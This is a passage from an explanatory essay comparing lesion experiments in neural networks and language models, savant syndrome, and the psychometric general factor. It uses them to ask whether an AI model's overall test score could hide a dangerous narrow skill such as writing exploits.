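Small networks sometimes show the opposite pattern, which Bullinaria traces to individual units with too much influence. Each output depends on the sum of many positive and negative contributions. In a small network, one contribution can be larger than the whole sum because others partly cancel it. Removing that unit changes the answer completely, so the unit behaves like a small module. Such contributions were common in a network with 30 hidden units and rare in one with 100. Bullinaria concludes that a network may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units before its lesion results can be trusted. As he and Chater enlarged their networks, the apparent double dissociations turned into single ones.

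By that standard, Juola and Plunkett's network may well have been too small, with 200 hidden units for more than 3,000 word forms. Bullinaria does not dismiss Plaut's result on those grounds, and accepts that the two routes contributed different amounts to processing the two kinds of word. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call the routes modules, and he would prefer that everyone stopped using the word.

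Bullinaria's results include an important exception. Frequent words, like regular ones, are easier to learn and harder to lose. When irregular words are common and regular words are rare, the two effects oppose each other, and their balance can shift as damage increases. He writes that this can produce a strong double dissociation in a large network without modules. So double dissociations disappear only if the two kinds of item differ in regularity alone. Most pairs of abilities differ in many more ways, so a large network might be able to lose either one while keeping the other.

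### Language models with artificial aphasia

Modern language models have billions of weights, and most are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes it further. Since 2025 several groups have lesioned such models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Most tried to reproduce Broca's aphasia, which causes halting speech with few grammatical words, or Wernicke's aphasia, which causes fluent speech that makes little sense.

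*Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) reported that lesions could reproduce both types in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared a model of this kind, OLMoE, with OLMo, a similar model without experts. They trained copies of both models, each copy on transcripts of people with one type of aphasia, and noted which parts contributed most. In the original models, they then disabled the parts linked to each type, up to 2% of the total, or about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. As a control, they disabled the same number of parts at random.

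Wang and colleagues scored the models on text versions of a clinical test, on which a person scoring above 93.8 out of 100 counts as normal. The undamaged models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Random lesions lowered the scores, but targeted lesions of the same size lowered them further. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with a Broca lesion replied only "Yes", while OLMo with a Wernicke lesion replied "You are not an AI model."

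In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up doing about equal harm, while in OLMoE the Wernicke lesion did more. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, separates the two functions more. But the clinical score is a total over speech, comprehension, repetition and naming, so a larger fall shows that one lesion did more damage overall, not that the two lesions caused opposite patterns of loss.

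*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) examined more directly whether lesions that produce the two types of aphasia affect the same parts of a model. Eleven models retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A search program disabled attention heads until a classifier trained on patients' speech labeled the answer as the target type. It then restored any heads it could without losing that result. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts, including those that aimed at aphasia of any type.

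The Broca and Wernicke lesions overlapped heavily. For the same model and task, they typically shared 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and overall they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. If removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, it usually made the answer more Wernicke-like too.

The classifier also found the intended type in only 1 of 184 answers to new prompts, although the lesions had clearly damaged the models' language in general. This is weak evidence for a dissociation. The program had searched for heads that would make one particular answer look right, and the intended type seems to be mostly limited to that answer.

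In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) set between a quarter and all of the weights in one component to zero, one layer at a time. They recorded which symptoms appeared, without trying to produce any particular type of aphasia. Their main results come from more than 112,000 answers by five models with about a billion weights each. To separate the type of damage from its severity, they compared attention and feed-forward lesions in the same model, at the same layer and with the same proportion of weights removed.

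The two kinds of lesion did about equal harm, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of answers after attention damage and 59.4% after feed-forward damage. The mix of symptoms differed reliably but not by much. Feed-forward damage led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, and attention damage led relatively more often to problems resembling disordered speech sounds and broken fluency.

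Neither looked much like human aphasia. The lesioned models got stuck in repetitive loops in 43.4% of their answers, compared with 10.9% of the human texts, which came from people with and without aphasia. Trouble finding words appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' answers. Roll and colleagues find that some lesions resemble some types of aphasia more than others, but they think earlier reports overstated such resemblances.

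### Lesions that separate language from reasoning

Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia are both language disorders, so it is perhaps unsurprising that the lesions overlap. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared abilities that are less closely related. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

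For each task, they made pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as two sums that differ in one number. They estimated how much each feed-forward unit contributed to getting the answer right and selected the top 0.1%. Then they disrupted those units while the model worked on a different task.

Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the other task came from the same domain, but by 2.5% when it came from a different domain. The number of disrupted units was the same in both cases, so the size of the lesion cannot explain the difference.

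| Units disrupted | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | less than 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Language and formal reasoning showed a clear double dissociation in these models. Disrupting the language units harmed language tasks far more than mathematics, logic and code, and disrupting the formal reasoning units had the opposite effect. In the answers Han and colleagues inspected, models with language lesions made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned correctly, while models with physical reasoning lesions wrote grammatical sentences that reached wrong conclusions.

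Part of this separation could reflect the form of the questions. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks used the same layout, and tasks within a domain share vocabulary. Han and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They tested GPT-2, an old model that represents the meanings of words but could not do the reasoning tasks, and found only the broad split between language and everything else. They also found that the overlap between tasks was more informative than the similarity of their wording. Their evidence for separation is much stronger than the evidence from artificial aphasia, though it comes from short questions rather than long pieces of work.

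Other experiments suggest that the degree of separation varies between models. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) compared grammatical rules based on nested phrases with artificial rules based on word order. Disabling the units most important for one kind of rule generally impaired performance on that kind more than on the other. Most of the exceptions involved smaller models or Japanese, which was less common in the training data.

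*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compared attention heads that copy exact text with heads that copy concepts. In Llama-2-7b, disabling the text-copying heads did not affect the model's accuracy on synonyms, which was already low. In Pythia-6.9b, the same kind of lesion also impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Two abilities that can be separated by a lesion in one model may therefore be harder to separate in another.

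### Why damage can mislead

A lesion to part of a network can impair performance on a task even if that part did nothing important for the task. During training, each layer adapts to the signals that earlier layers normally send. If a researcher silences an attention head, later layers receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training, and they may malfunction.

Han and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing each unit's activity with its activity on the alternative version of the question. This keeps the signals within their normal range, but it also gives the model information that points to the wrong answer. They found similar results when they used average activity or zero. Roll and colleagues also got similar results when they replaced weights with their average instead of zero. Abnormal signals are therefore unlikely to explain all the results of these two studies.

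In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models*, restoring a single missing attention head usually got rid of the aphasia-like answer, but a classifier judged 80% of the resulting answers to be machine gibberish and only 13% to be normal speech. If the lesion had simply removed part of an ability, restoring a head should have brought the model a little closer to normal. Removing random directions from the model's internal activity also got rid of nearly all the aphasia-like answers, again mostly without restoring normal speech. The search for lesions seems to have found a fragile state of the whole model.

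The opposite mistake is to conclude that part of a network does not matter because damaging it has no visible effect, when other parts may have compensated. Subtractivity, the assumption that undamaged parts carry on much as before, is therefore no safer for language models than for patients. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives compensation as a reason for caution about experiments that disable only a few attention heads. Roll and colleagues found that damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms in a model with seven billion weights, whereas damage to several layers at once did. A researcher who tested only one layer at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered.

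### Behavioural and architectural independence

These experiments bear on two kinds of independence. Two abilities are behaviourally independent to the extent that a system can be good at one and bad at the other, and architecturally independent to the extent that different parts of the system produce them.

As Davies points out, two tasks may share most of their components, so behavioural independence does not prove architectural independence. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) gives the example of two people with allergies, where one can eat peanuts but not prawns and the other the reverse. This does not show that people have separate digestive systems for peanuts and prawns.

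Two tasks can dissociate even when they normally use exactly the same parts, if only one of them has a back-up for the damaged part. Chater imagines a person who normally stands up and uses the right hand both to write on a blackboard and to pick fruit. If the right hand is injured, the person can still pick fruit with the left but cannot write. If the legs are injured, the person can still write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit.

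Language models can behave similarly. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) set small groups of weights to zero in six multilingual models. Removing the 1% of weights that mattered for all the languages ruined one model's ability to predict text. Removing weights that mattered mainly for one language left the model working overall, but chiefly reduced how well its internal activity could predict brain responses in native speakers of that language. Cui and colleagues conclude that the models have a "shared backbone with embedded specializations".

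*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes lesions to a simple electrical system and argues that double dissociations usually fail to reveal a system's modules. Even when abilities do rely on separate parts of a system, they can be similarly strong. Han and colleagues' models used largely different units for language and physical reasoning, yet before any damage they scored 85% on the language tasks and 81% on the physical ones, partly because the researchers had chosen tasks the models could do. Epoch AI suggests that separate abilities may also improve together because developers work on all of them.

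To decide whether an overall score can hide a dangerous skill, an evaluator needs to know only whether the skill can vary independently of the score, not whether the two depend on separate modules. Suppose writing exploits requires almost all the machinery of ordinary programming plus one small extra component. Two models might then be nearly identical inside and score the same on a programming test, although only one could write exploits. An evaluator who relied on the programming score would miss the difference, even if the two skills shared 99% of their parts.

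An evaluator can ask whether two scores can diverge without first settling what counts as a module. Architecture matters more for other purposes, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model without harming the rest. It can also help explain why a skill has dissociated from the others, or help identify which skills might do so next.

Lesion experiments show that a trained network can lose much of one ability and keep most of another, so a model's abilities need not all fall together. They do not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, or that one skill can rise far above the others. If someone damaged a highly capable model so that it failed most tests but could still write exploits, its low overall score would be misleading, but the model would have learned that skill while it was still highly capable.

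## Savant syndrome: one high skill beside low general ability

Savant syndrome is evidence that one of a person's skills can far exceed the others. The British doctor John Langdon Down gave the first specific account of the condition in a London lecture in 1887. One of the ten patients he described had memorised a history of the Roman Empire and could recite it forwards or backwards. Treffert (2009), in *The savant syndrome*, describes such a skill as an "island of genius" in a person with serious mental disabilities. He estimates that about half of savants are autistic. The others have another developmental disability, or an injury or disease of the nervous system.

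### High for the person, or high by any standard

Treffert distinguishes three levels of savant skill. Splinter skills are the most common, and include memorising licence plates, maps or the sounds of vacuum cleaner motors. Talented savants have a more polished skill, such as music or drawing, that stands out against their disability. Prodigious savants have a skill that would be spectacular in anyone, and Treffert guessed from experience that fewer than 100 known prodigious savants were alive. In the largest study he describes, the psychologist Robyn Young gave standard tests to 51 savants from several countries. She rated 12 as prodigious, 20 as talented and 19 as having splinter skills.

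Only prodigious savants are a good parallel for a dangerous AI system. A language model that is very bad at most tasks and mediocre at writing exploits has an uneven profile, but the harm it could do depends on how good the exploits are, no matter how bad its other work is.

### How common savants are

The usual estimate is that one in ten autistic people has savant skills. Treffert traces it to a 1978 survey of 5,400 autistic children, 531 of whom had special abilities according to their parents. Beate Hermelin, who studied savants for 20 years, thought the true share might be as low as one or two in 200. Other estimates are much higher. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites a figure of up to 37% from Howlin and colleagues (2009), who used psychometric tests as well as parents' reports. Daniel and Menashe (2020), in *Exploring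 the familial role of social responsiveness differences between savant and non-savant children with autism*, found a special skill in 712 of 2,744 children, or 26%.

Meilleur, Jelenic and Mottron (2014), in *Prevalence of Clinically and Empirically Defined Talents and Strengths in Autism*, point out that much of this spread comes from what researchers count as a talent. Parents may also overrate their child's skill or not know about it. Bouvet and colleagues (2014), in *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia*, describe an autistic savant, FC, who could name the weekday for 18 of 20 past and future dates. His parents knew that calendars had interested him since he was six, but they did not know he could do this until the researchers tested him.

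The figures for autism also don't show how often a savant skill accompanies low general ability, because many autistic people have average or high IQs. In Daniel and Menashe's sample, the children with special skills had higher IQs than the others. Surveys of people with intellectual disabilities are more relevant, and they found far lower rates. Treffert reports one survey of people in institutions that found about one savant in 2,000, and a later survey of 583 facilities that found 1.4 in 1,000. Few of those savants were probably prodigious.

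### Christopher, who learned more than twenty languages

Christopher, born in England in 1962, can read, write, speak, understand and translate more than twenty languages with varying fluency, according to *The Signs of a Savant*, by Smith, Tsimpli and colleagues. He lives in sheltered accommodation because he cannot look after himself, and he cannot manage noughts and crosses. The average score on each of the tests below is 100.

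| Test | Christopher's age | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Wechsler, non-verbal part | 13 and 27 | 42 and 52 |
| Wechsler, verbal part | 13 and 27 | 89 and 98 |
| Raven's matrices (visual patterns) | 14 and 32 | 75 and 76 |
| Draw a Man | 14 and 32 | 40 and 63 |
| Columbia Greystone Mental Maturity Scale | 29 | 56 |
| Peabody picture vocabulary | 28 | English 121, German 114, French 110, Spanish 89 |

The midpoint of his two adult Wechsler scores is 75, which is far from both. His verbal score was 98, almost exactly average, and a psychologist who saw it would have had no reason to suspect that he could translate Portuguese into Polish.

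In *On Language Savants and the Structure of the Mind*, Bates (1997) questions whether Christopher is a language savant and suggests he might be "a man with normal language but severely impaired visual-spatial skills". Even his worst non-verbal scores correspond to a mental age of at least five, and children learn most of their grammar before that age, so his English needs no special explanation. If Bates is right, Christopher's overall results are low largely because many of the tests involve seeing, copying or arranging shapes.

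His skill with foreign languages is harder to explain away, but it is uneven too. Smith and Tsimpli, writing in the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, call his vocabulary phenomenal but say his syntax is less striking. He makes many mistakes and seems to filter every language through English.

### Working out a weekday

Many savants can name the weekday of a date years away, a skill psychologists call calendar calculation. The procedure is simple, even though the skill looks like a feat of intellect. To find the weekday of 6 December 2026, we only need to know that 1 January 2000 was a Saturday, how long the months are, and which years are leap years. We count the days between the two dates, discarding multiples of seven as we go because weekdays repeat every seven days.

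1. **Years.** An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day, so it moves the weekday forward by one. A leap year moves it forward by two. From 1 January 2000 to 1 January 2026 there are 26 years, seven of them leap years, which makes 26 + 7 = 33 days. Discarding 28 leaves 5. Five days after Saturday is Thursday, so 2026 began on a Thursday.
2. **Months.** January has four weeks and three days, so it adds 3. The months from January to November add 3, 0, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 and 2, a total of 26. Discarding 21 leaves 5. Five days after Thursday is Tuesday, so 1 December is a Tuesday.
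3. **Days.** The 6th is five days after the 1st, so 6 December 2026 is a Sunday.

Anyone who memorises the twelve monthly totals can work out the weekday of a date with a few small sums. Another shortcut is to reuse a memorised year, since there are only 14 possible calendars: a year can start on any of seven weekdays and may or may not be a leap year. Kennedy and Squire (2007), in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, note that the pattern repeats every 28 years. (The repetition fails across a year such as 1900, which was not a leap year.) 2026 therefore has the same calendar as 1998, so someone who knows 1998 by heart only has to subtract 28.

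Kennedy and Squire tested two savants, DG and RN, on naming the day of the week for more than 1,500 dates. DG, aged nine or ten, got 82% right for the years 1993 to 1998 and took less than five seconds on average. RN, in his thirties, got 78% right for 1971 to 1999. Guessing would get 14% right. Neither seemed to know that calendars repeat every 28 years, and both did badly outside a limited range of years. When DG was older, he got 94% right for 1985 to 2007 but only 31% for 2008 to 2018, even though 2009, for example, has the same calendar as 1998. Kennedy and Squire think both had memorised calendars.

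Other savants do use rules. Hermelin and O'Connor (1986) tested savants on three regularities of the calendar and found that each could use at least some of them. One of them, FC, told the researchers that he thought of the days as musical notes, with C as Monday and B as Sunday. A musical scale, like the week, starts again after seven steps.

People without disabilities can also learn the skill. Hughes and colleagues taught it in about 35 minutes, after which even people with neither autism nor a savant skill got about 75% right. *It will happen on the 32nd of the month*, an article in the education magazine Tes, describes a Princeton mathematics professor who devised his own method as a teenager and was faster than all but one of six savants. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* suggests that the skill is rare in the general population because few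 people are interested enough to learn it.

A small artificial neural network can also learn calendar calculation, the skill of naming the weekday for a given date. In *Learning Statistically Neutral Tasks without Expert Guidance*, Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma trained a network with 25 hidden units and about 2,500 connections on a fifth of the dates from 1950 to 1999. On new dates from the same period, it did much better than the average human calendar calculator in an earlier report, but it could not do any other task.

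### Does the skill depend on IQ?

In *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000) studied ten calendar savants with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs tended to name weekdays more accurately and to know more of the calendar's regularities. The researchers concluded that the talent depends on intelligence. Similarly, only the more able savants in Hermelin and O'Connor's earlier experiments could use all three calendar rules.

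Kennedy and Squire wrote in 2007 that there was no evidence of the link, citing a 1984 study. The later study deserves more weight than the 1984 one, but it included only ten people. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the link could be much weaker or stronger than it appeared.

Even a strong link between IQ and a savant skill would be compatible with a dissociation. Suppose that savants with an IQ of 97 are better at naming the weekday of a given date than savants with an IQ of 50. Those with an IQ of 50 may still be far better at it than almost everyone with an IQ of 100. IQ would then help predict which savants are better, but predictions of their skill based on IQ would be far too low for all of them. Likewise, an overall score for AI models could correlate with a dangerous skill and still be a badly wrong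 guide to that skill in a few models.

### A spared module, practice or attention to detail?

Smith and colleagues favour a modular explanation, in which language is partly independent of the rest of the mind and Christopher's language faculty survived whatever impaired his other abilities. To test this, Smith and Tsimpli taught him an invented language that included rules unlike those of any human language. They expected him to fail on these rules and undergraduates to work them out by general reasoning. The results broadly matched, except that the students also failed to learn a rule that required counting words. The experiment suggests that Christopher learns languages without much help from general reasoning, but it does not show that he was born with a separate system for them. Bates points out that some people with intellectual disabilities can recognise every American car made since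 the Second World War, and nobody concludes that the brain has an innate module for cars. She suspects that any modules in the brain develop through learning.

Savant skills may instead come from practice. Bates cites an experiment in which a student of average IQ learned to repeat strings of nearly 80 random digits after about 230 hours of training. Savants may well practise more than other people, since those studied by Hughes and colleagues reported more obsessional behaviour than other autistic adults. A savant can also learn quickly. DG's accuracy for dates in 1993 rose from 37% to 96% between two sessions two and a half weeks apart. His father later told Kennedy and Squire that DG had lost interest in calendars and begun memorising highway maps.

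According to Tes, the psychologists Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor had several reasons to doubt that practice is enough to explain calendar skill. The skill often appears suddenly between the ages of five and eight, apparently without teaching, and most savants cannot explain how they do it. These reasons are not decisive, because a child alone with a calendar can practise a great deal without an adult noticing. A case in Treffert (2014) is harder to explain by practice alone, because an eight-year-old boy began to show exceptional calendar skills after surgeons removed the left half of his brain.

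A third explanation is that autistic people notice details where others see the whole, which helps them find regularities. If so, calendar savants should do well on Block Design, a test of copying a pattern with coloured blocks, which is easier for people who readily see the pattern's parts. But the ten savants in the study by O'Connor and colleagues had unexceptional scores. Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, goes further and proposes that everyone has such skills, but only savants can access the raw information that other brains keep from awareness.

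Hughes and colleagues found mixed support for these ideas. Autistic savants reported greater sensitivity to sights and sounds than other autistic adults, and a stronger drive to analyse systems. But when they learned calendar calculation from scratch, they were no more accurate than the other participants, contrary to what theories of superior pattern detection predict. The savants had classified themselves as such, and the researchers recruited only high-functioning adults, so the result may not apply to someone like Christopher.

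None of the three explanations covers all the cases. Practice seems to play a large part in most of them, but something must also lead a child to spend years on calendars. Memory matters too, but savants' superior memory is often specific to their talent, as Heavey (1997) found in ten calendar savants.

### What savants mean for general intelligence

Because Christopher's scores ranged from 40 to more than 120, Smith and Tsimpli called it "silly" to assign anyone a single IQ. The psychologist John Radford replied that this was like finding a man with one enormously strong little finger and concluding that Daley Thompson, the Olympic decathlon champion, had no all-round athletic ability. Radford is right that one exception does not disprove a pattern that holds for most people, but a single IQ score would still not help anyone who needed to know about one exceptional skill.

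Nettelbeck and Young (1996), in *Intelligence and savant syndrome*, argue that a theory of intelligence has to explain both savants and the general factor in people's test scores. They reject Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences because it ignores the evidence for a general factor, and Philip Vernon's hierarchical theory because it does not allow for high skill that is independent of general intelligence. In their view, savants combine a sound but narrowly focused long-term memory with a specific aptitude, and their skills are "not intelligent". That may be a reasonable way to use the word, but calling a skill unintelligent would not make it less dangerous.

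Miller's (1999) review, *The savant syndrome*, found that savants' skills have much in common with the same skills in people without disabilities. It also found that savants usually perform at a normal level on at least some parts of standard intelligence tests. Scores on the separate parts would therefore often reveal abilities that the total hides, but not necessarily the outstanding skill, as Christopher's verbal score of 98 shows.

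### How far the analogy with AI goes

Savants show that a person can have a low overall score and an outstanding skill, but only certain skills seem to stand out in this way. Treffert lists five main areas: music, art, calendar calculation, mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skills. Skill with languages, like Christopher's, is among the rarer cases. The 51 savants Young studied had skills that were rigid, highly structured and based on rules. Treffert once thought savants were not very creative, but later decided he had been wrong. The pianist Leslie Lemke, for example, began by reproducing pieces he had heard, went on to improvise, and now composes songs. All of this is still music, though, while running a company or a criminal investigation requires many abilities at once and the rules are seldom clear.

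Many harmful projects also require several abilities. Suppose a project has five steps, each requiring a different ability, and a model succeeds 99% of the time at one step and 30% of the time at each of the others. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole project less than 1% of the time (0.99 × 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008), so its one outstanding skill is almost useless on its own.

It becomes much more useful if a person can do the rest. If someone with a 90% success rate on each of the other four steps takes them over, the project succeeds about 65% of the time (0.99 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.65). Smith and Tsimpli write that Christopher, for example, kept getting lost on holiday in Mallorca, but his fellow tourists were glad to have him interpret between German and Spanish. They did not need him to find the way. Similarly, an attacker might not need a model to plan an operation if the model could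 write an exploit that the attacker could not.

The narrow range of savant skills may also be a poor guide to which skills will stand out in AI. A child can study a calendar or a piano alone for years without a teacher, whereas a developer can choose what a model practises. Programming has strict rules, and a computer can often check at once whether a program works, so in this respect writing exploits is more like calendar calculation than laboratory biology is.

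## The general factor in human test scores, and what brain damage does to it

Savants are striking because mental abilities tend to correlate. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at arithmetic, at puzzles with shapes and at remembering lists of words. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. When a group of people takes a battery of tests, scores on each test correlate positively with scores on every other.

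### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904 Spearman reported a study of boys at a preparatory school. He took their exam results in four subjects, adjusted them for age, and measured the smallest difference in pitch each boy could hear. For the 22 boys who took music lessons, he also obtained a ranking of musical talent. All the correlations between these measures were positive.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
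|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Spearman found that musical talent correlated more strongly with performance in classics than with the ability to tell pitches apart. He concluded that dissimilar abilities correlate only because they all draw, to different degrees, on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group.

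With a sample of only 22, the correlation of 0.40 between pitch and music is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.7. Spearman also read too much into his data. Imprecise tests correlate less strongly than the abilities behind them, so he devised a correction that raises the observed correlation. At a village school, it raised the average correlation between the children's intelligence and the sharpness of their senses from 0.38 to 1.01. He took this as a sign that the two had the same common element, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the correction was evidently rough.

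Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that researchers have found the positive manifold with many sets of tests and in many populations.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's model splits each test score into two parts:

score = loading × g + a part specific to the test

Here g is the person's level on the general factor. Both g and the score are measured in standard deviations from the average. The specific part covers luck on the day and any skill that only this test requires. Jensen (1984), in *General Intelligence Factor*, describes the loading as the test's correlation with a hypothetical test that measures only g.

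The model also predicts how strongly any two tests correlate. Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8 and a puzzle test has a loading of 0.7.

1. A person's vocabulary score is 0.8g + v, and the same person's puzzle score is 0.7g + p, where v and p are the specific parts.
2. For scores in these units, the correlation is the average, across people, of one score multiplied by the other.
3. Multiplying out gives 0.56g² + 0.8gp + 0.7gv + vp.
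4. The average of g² is 1, because g has a standard deviation of 1. The other three terms average zero, because the model assumes that the specific parts are unrelated to g and to each other.
5. The correlation is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

In Spearman's table, the three correlations among classics, English and mathematics fit loadings of about 0.92, 0.84 and 0.76. Music correlates 0.63 with classics, so its loading should be about 0.63 ÷ 0.92 = 0.68. The model then predicts that music will correlate 0.57 with English (0.84 × 0.68) and 0.52 with mathematics (0.76 × 0.68). Spearman observed 0.51 for both, which is fairly close for such a small sample.

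Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. This share is 64% for the vocabulary test and 49% for the puzzle test. According to Krakauer, a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation across a whole battery.

That leaves a lot of room for a person's score to differ from what g predicts. Suppose we put the puzzle test on the IQ scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If we know nothing about a person, we can be 95% confident that the score will lie between 71 and 129. If we know that the person's g is exactly average, the range is still about 40 points wide, from 79 to 121.

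Spearman knew about such exceptions, and wrote that the best musician in his school was "far from standing high intellectually". He saw no conflict with his theory, because a correlation is only a tendency, and a formula can estimate how often exceptions of a given size will occur if abilities follow a bell curve.

The bell curve predicts extreme cases poorly, however. If musical talent has a loading of 0.7 on the general factor, only about one in 200 million people with an IQ of 55 should have musical talent at least two standard deviations above average. That is far too few to explain the musical savants whom Treffert and others describe. The prediction fails because savants' abilities don't fit the formula's assumption that everyone's abilities vary in the usual way.

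### Broad and narrow abilities

Spearman's data already contained signs of abilities broader than a single test but narrower than g. He compared two Latin exams with two French ones. The Latin exams correlated 0.66 with each other and the French exams 0.71. If g were all that the four exams shared, a Latin exam and a French exam should have correlated about 0.68 on average, but they correlated 0.59. The two exams in each language had something in common that the exams in the other language lacked.

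Psychologists call such intermediate dimensions group factors. Louis Thurstone identified several of them, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation and associative memory. His method made g seem to disappear, and for a time psychologists argued about whether it existed. But the abilities he identified correlated with each other, and as Jensen explains, a factor analysis of those correlations produced g again. Later John Carroll surveyed many factor analyses and arranged the results in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow abilities at the bottom.

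Two of the broad abilities matter for the evidence from brain damage. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. A puzzle about which shape comes next in a series mostly tests fluid intelligence, while a vocabulary test mostly tests crystallised intelligence.

According to Jensen, nobody had managed to build a test that measured one of Thurstone's abilities without also measuring g. The purest tests measured one ability plus g, and g usually accounted for more of the variation in scores.

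### Four explanations of the same correlations

The factor model describes the correlations between test scores without explaining them. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical dimension, from psychological g, a single capacity in the mind or brain that would cause the correlations. There are at least four explanations for the correlations, and only one of them involves a psychological g.

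One explanation for g is that a single common cause affects performance on every test. Spearman thought of g as "mental energy" that a person could apply to any task, with some tasks needing more of it than others. Others have proposed that g is the speed or efficiency of the nervous system. On either view, people with more g do better on everything.

**Overlapping samples.** Godfrey Thomson suggested that the mind has very many small elements and that each test uses some of them. Suppose there are 10,000 independent elements, each stronger in some people than in others. A vocabulary test uses a random 6,400 of them and a puzzle test uses a random 4,900. On average, 64% of the puzzle test's elements, or 3,136, will also be in the vocabulary test. If each score is the sum of its elements, the correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 3,136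 ÷ 5,600 = 0.56. This is the same correlation as in the one-factor model, although none of the elements is general.

Han van der Maas and his colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities help each other grow, an idea called mutualism. A child who reads well meets more new words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up equal to its own starting advantage plus 0.3 times the other ability. Even if the starting advantages are uncorrelated, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55.

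**Process overlap.** Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway argued in 2016 that every test requires some processes specific to its content and some more general ones, such as keeping a goal in mind. Someone who loses track of the rule on half the questions in any difficult test will do badly on both shape puzzles and word puzzles, however good they are with shapes or words. In their account, tests correlate because they share several general processes, which need not form one ability. These processes are relatively few, and demanding tests rely on them especially often, whereas Thomson's many elements enter each test at random.

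### Why factor analysis cannot choose between them

Factor analysis starts from a table of correlations, so it cannot distinguish between explanations that produce the same table. Spearman's model and Thomson's can produce the same table for any number of tests. In Thomson's model, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the proportion of elements the first uses, multiplied by the square root of the proportion the second uses. These square roots behave exactly like loadings on a single factor, so a test that uses 64% of the elements has a loading of 0.8, and one that uses 49% has a loading of 0.7. Mutualism also produces the pattern of a single factor if many abilities all help each other equally.

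Different batteries give very nearly the same g. Krakauer cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which the general factors from independent batteries correlated above 0.95. A single cause would explain this, but so would Thomson's theory, because two large batteries would each use most of the same elements.

Researchers have to see what happens when one ability changes to tell the explanations apart. If training improves only the part of a vocabulary score that is specific to vocabulary, the common-cause model predicts no change in other tests. Thomson's theory predicts that other tests will improve to the extent that they use the elements the training strengthened. In the simplified version of mutualism, adding 10 points to the starting advantage in one ability eventually raises that ability by 11 points and the other by about 3.

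### How g and double dissociations can both be real

H.M. had a high IQ but could not form new memories, while K.F. could learn new material but not repeat three digits. Such dissociations concern the parts of one person's mind, so they are compatible with a general factor, g, which describes how people differ from one another.

Physical strength works in a similar way. Adults with a strong grip tend to have strong legs, because size, age and exercise affect both. But a person who breaks an arm loses grip strength and keeps their leg strength. The injury shows that arms and legs can fail separately, and it doesn't weaken the correlation across adults.

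A general factor also requires differences between people. If everyone had identical scores, there would be no g, although each person could still read, count and plan. We therefore can't infer from the existence of g how many parts a mind has.

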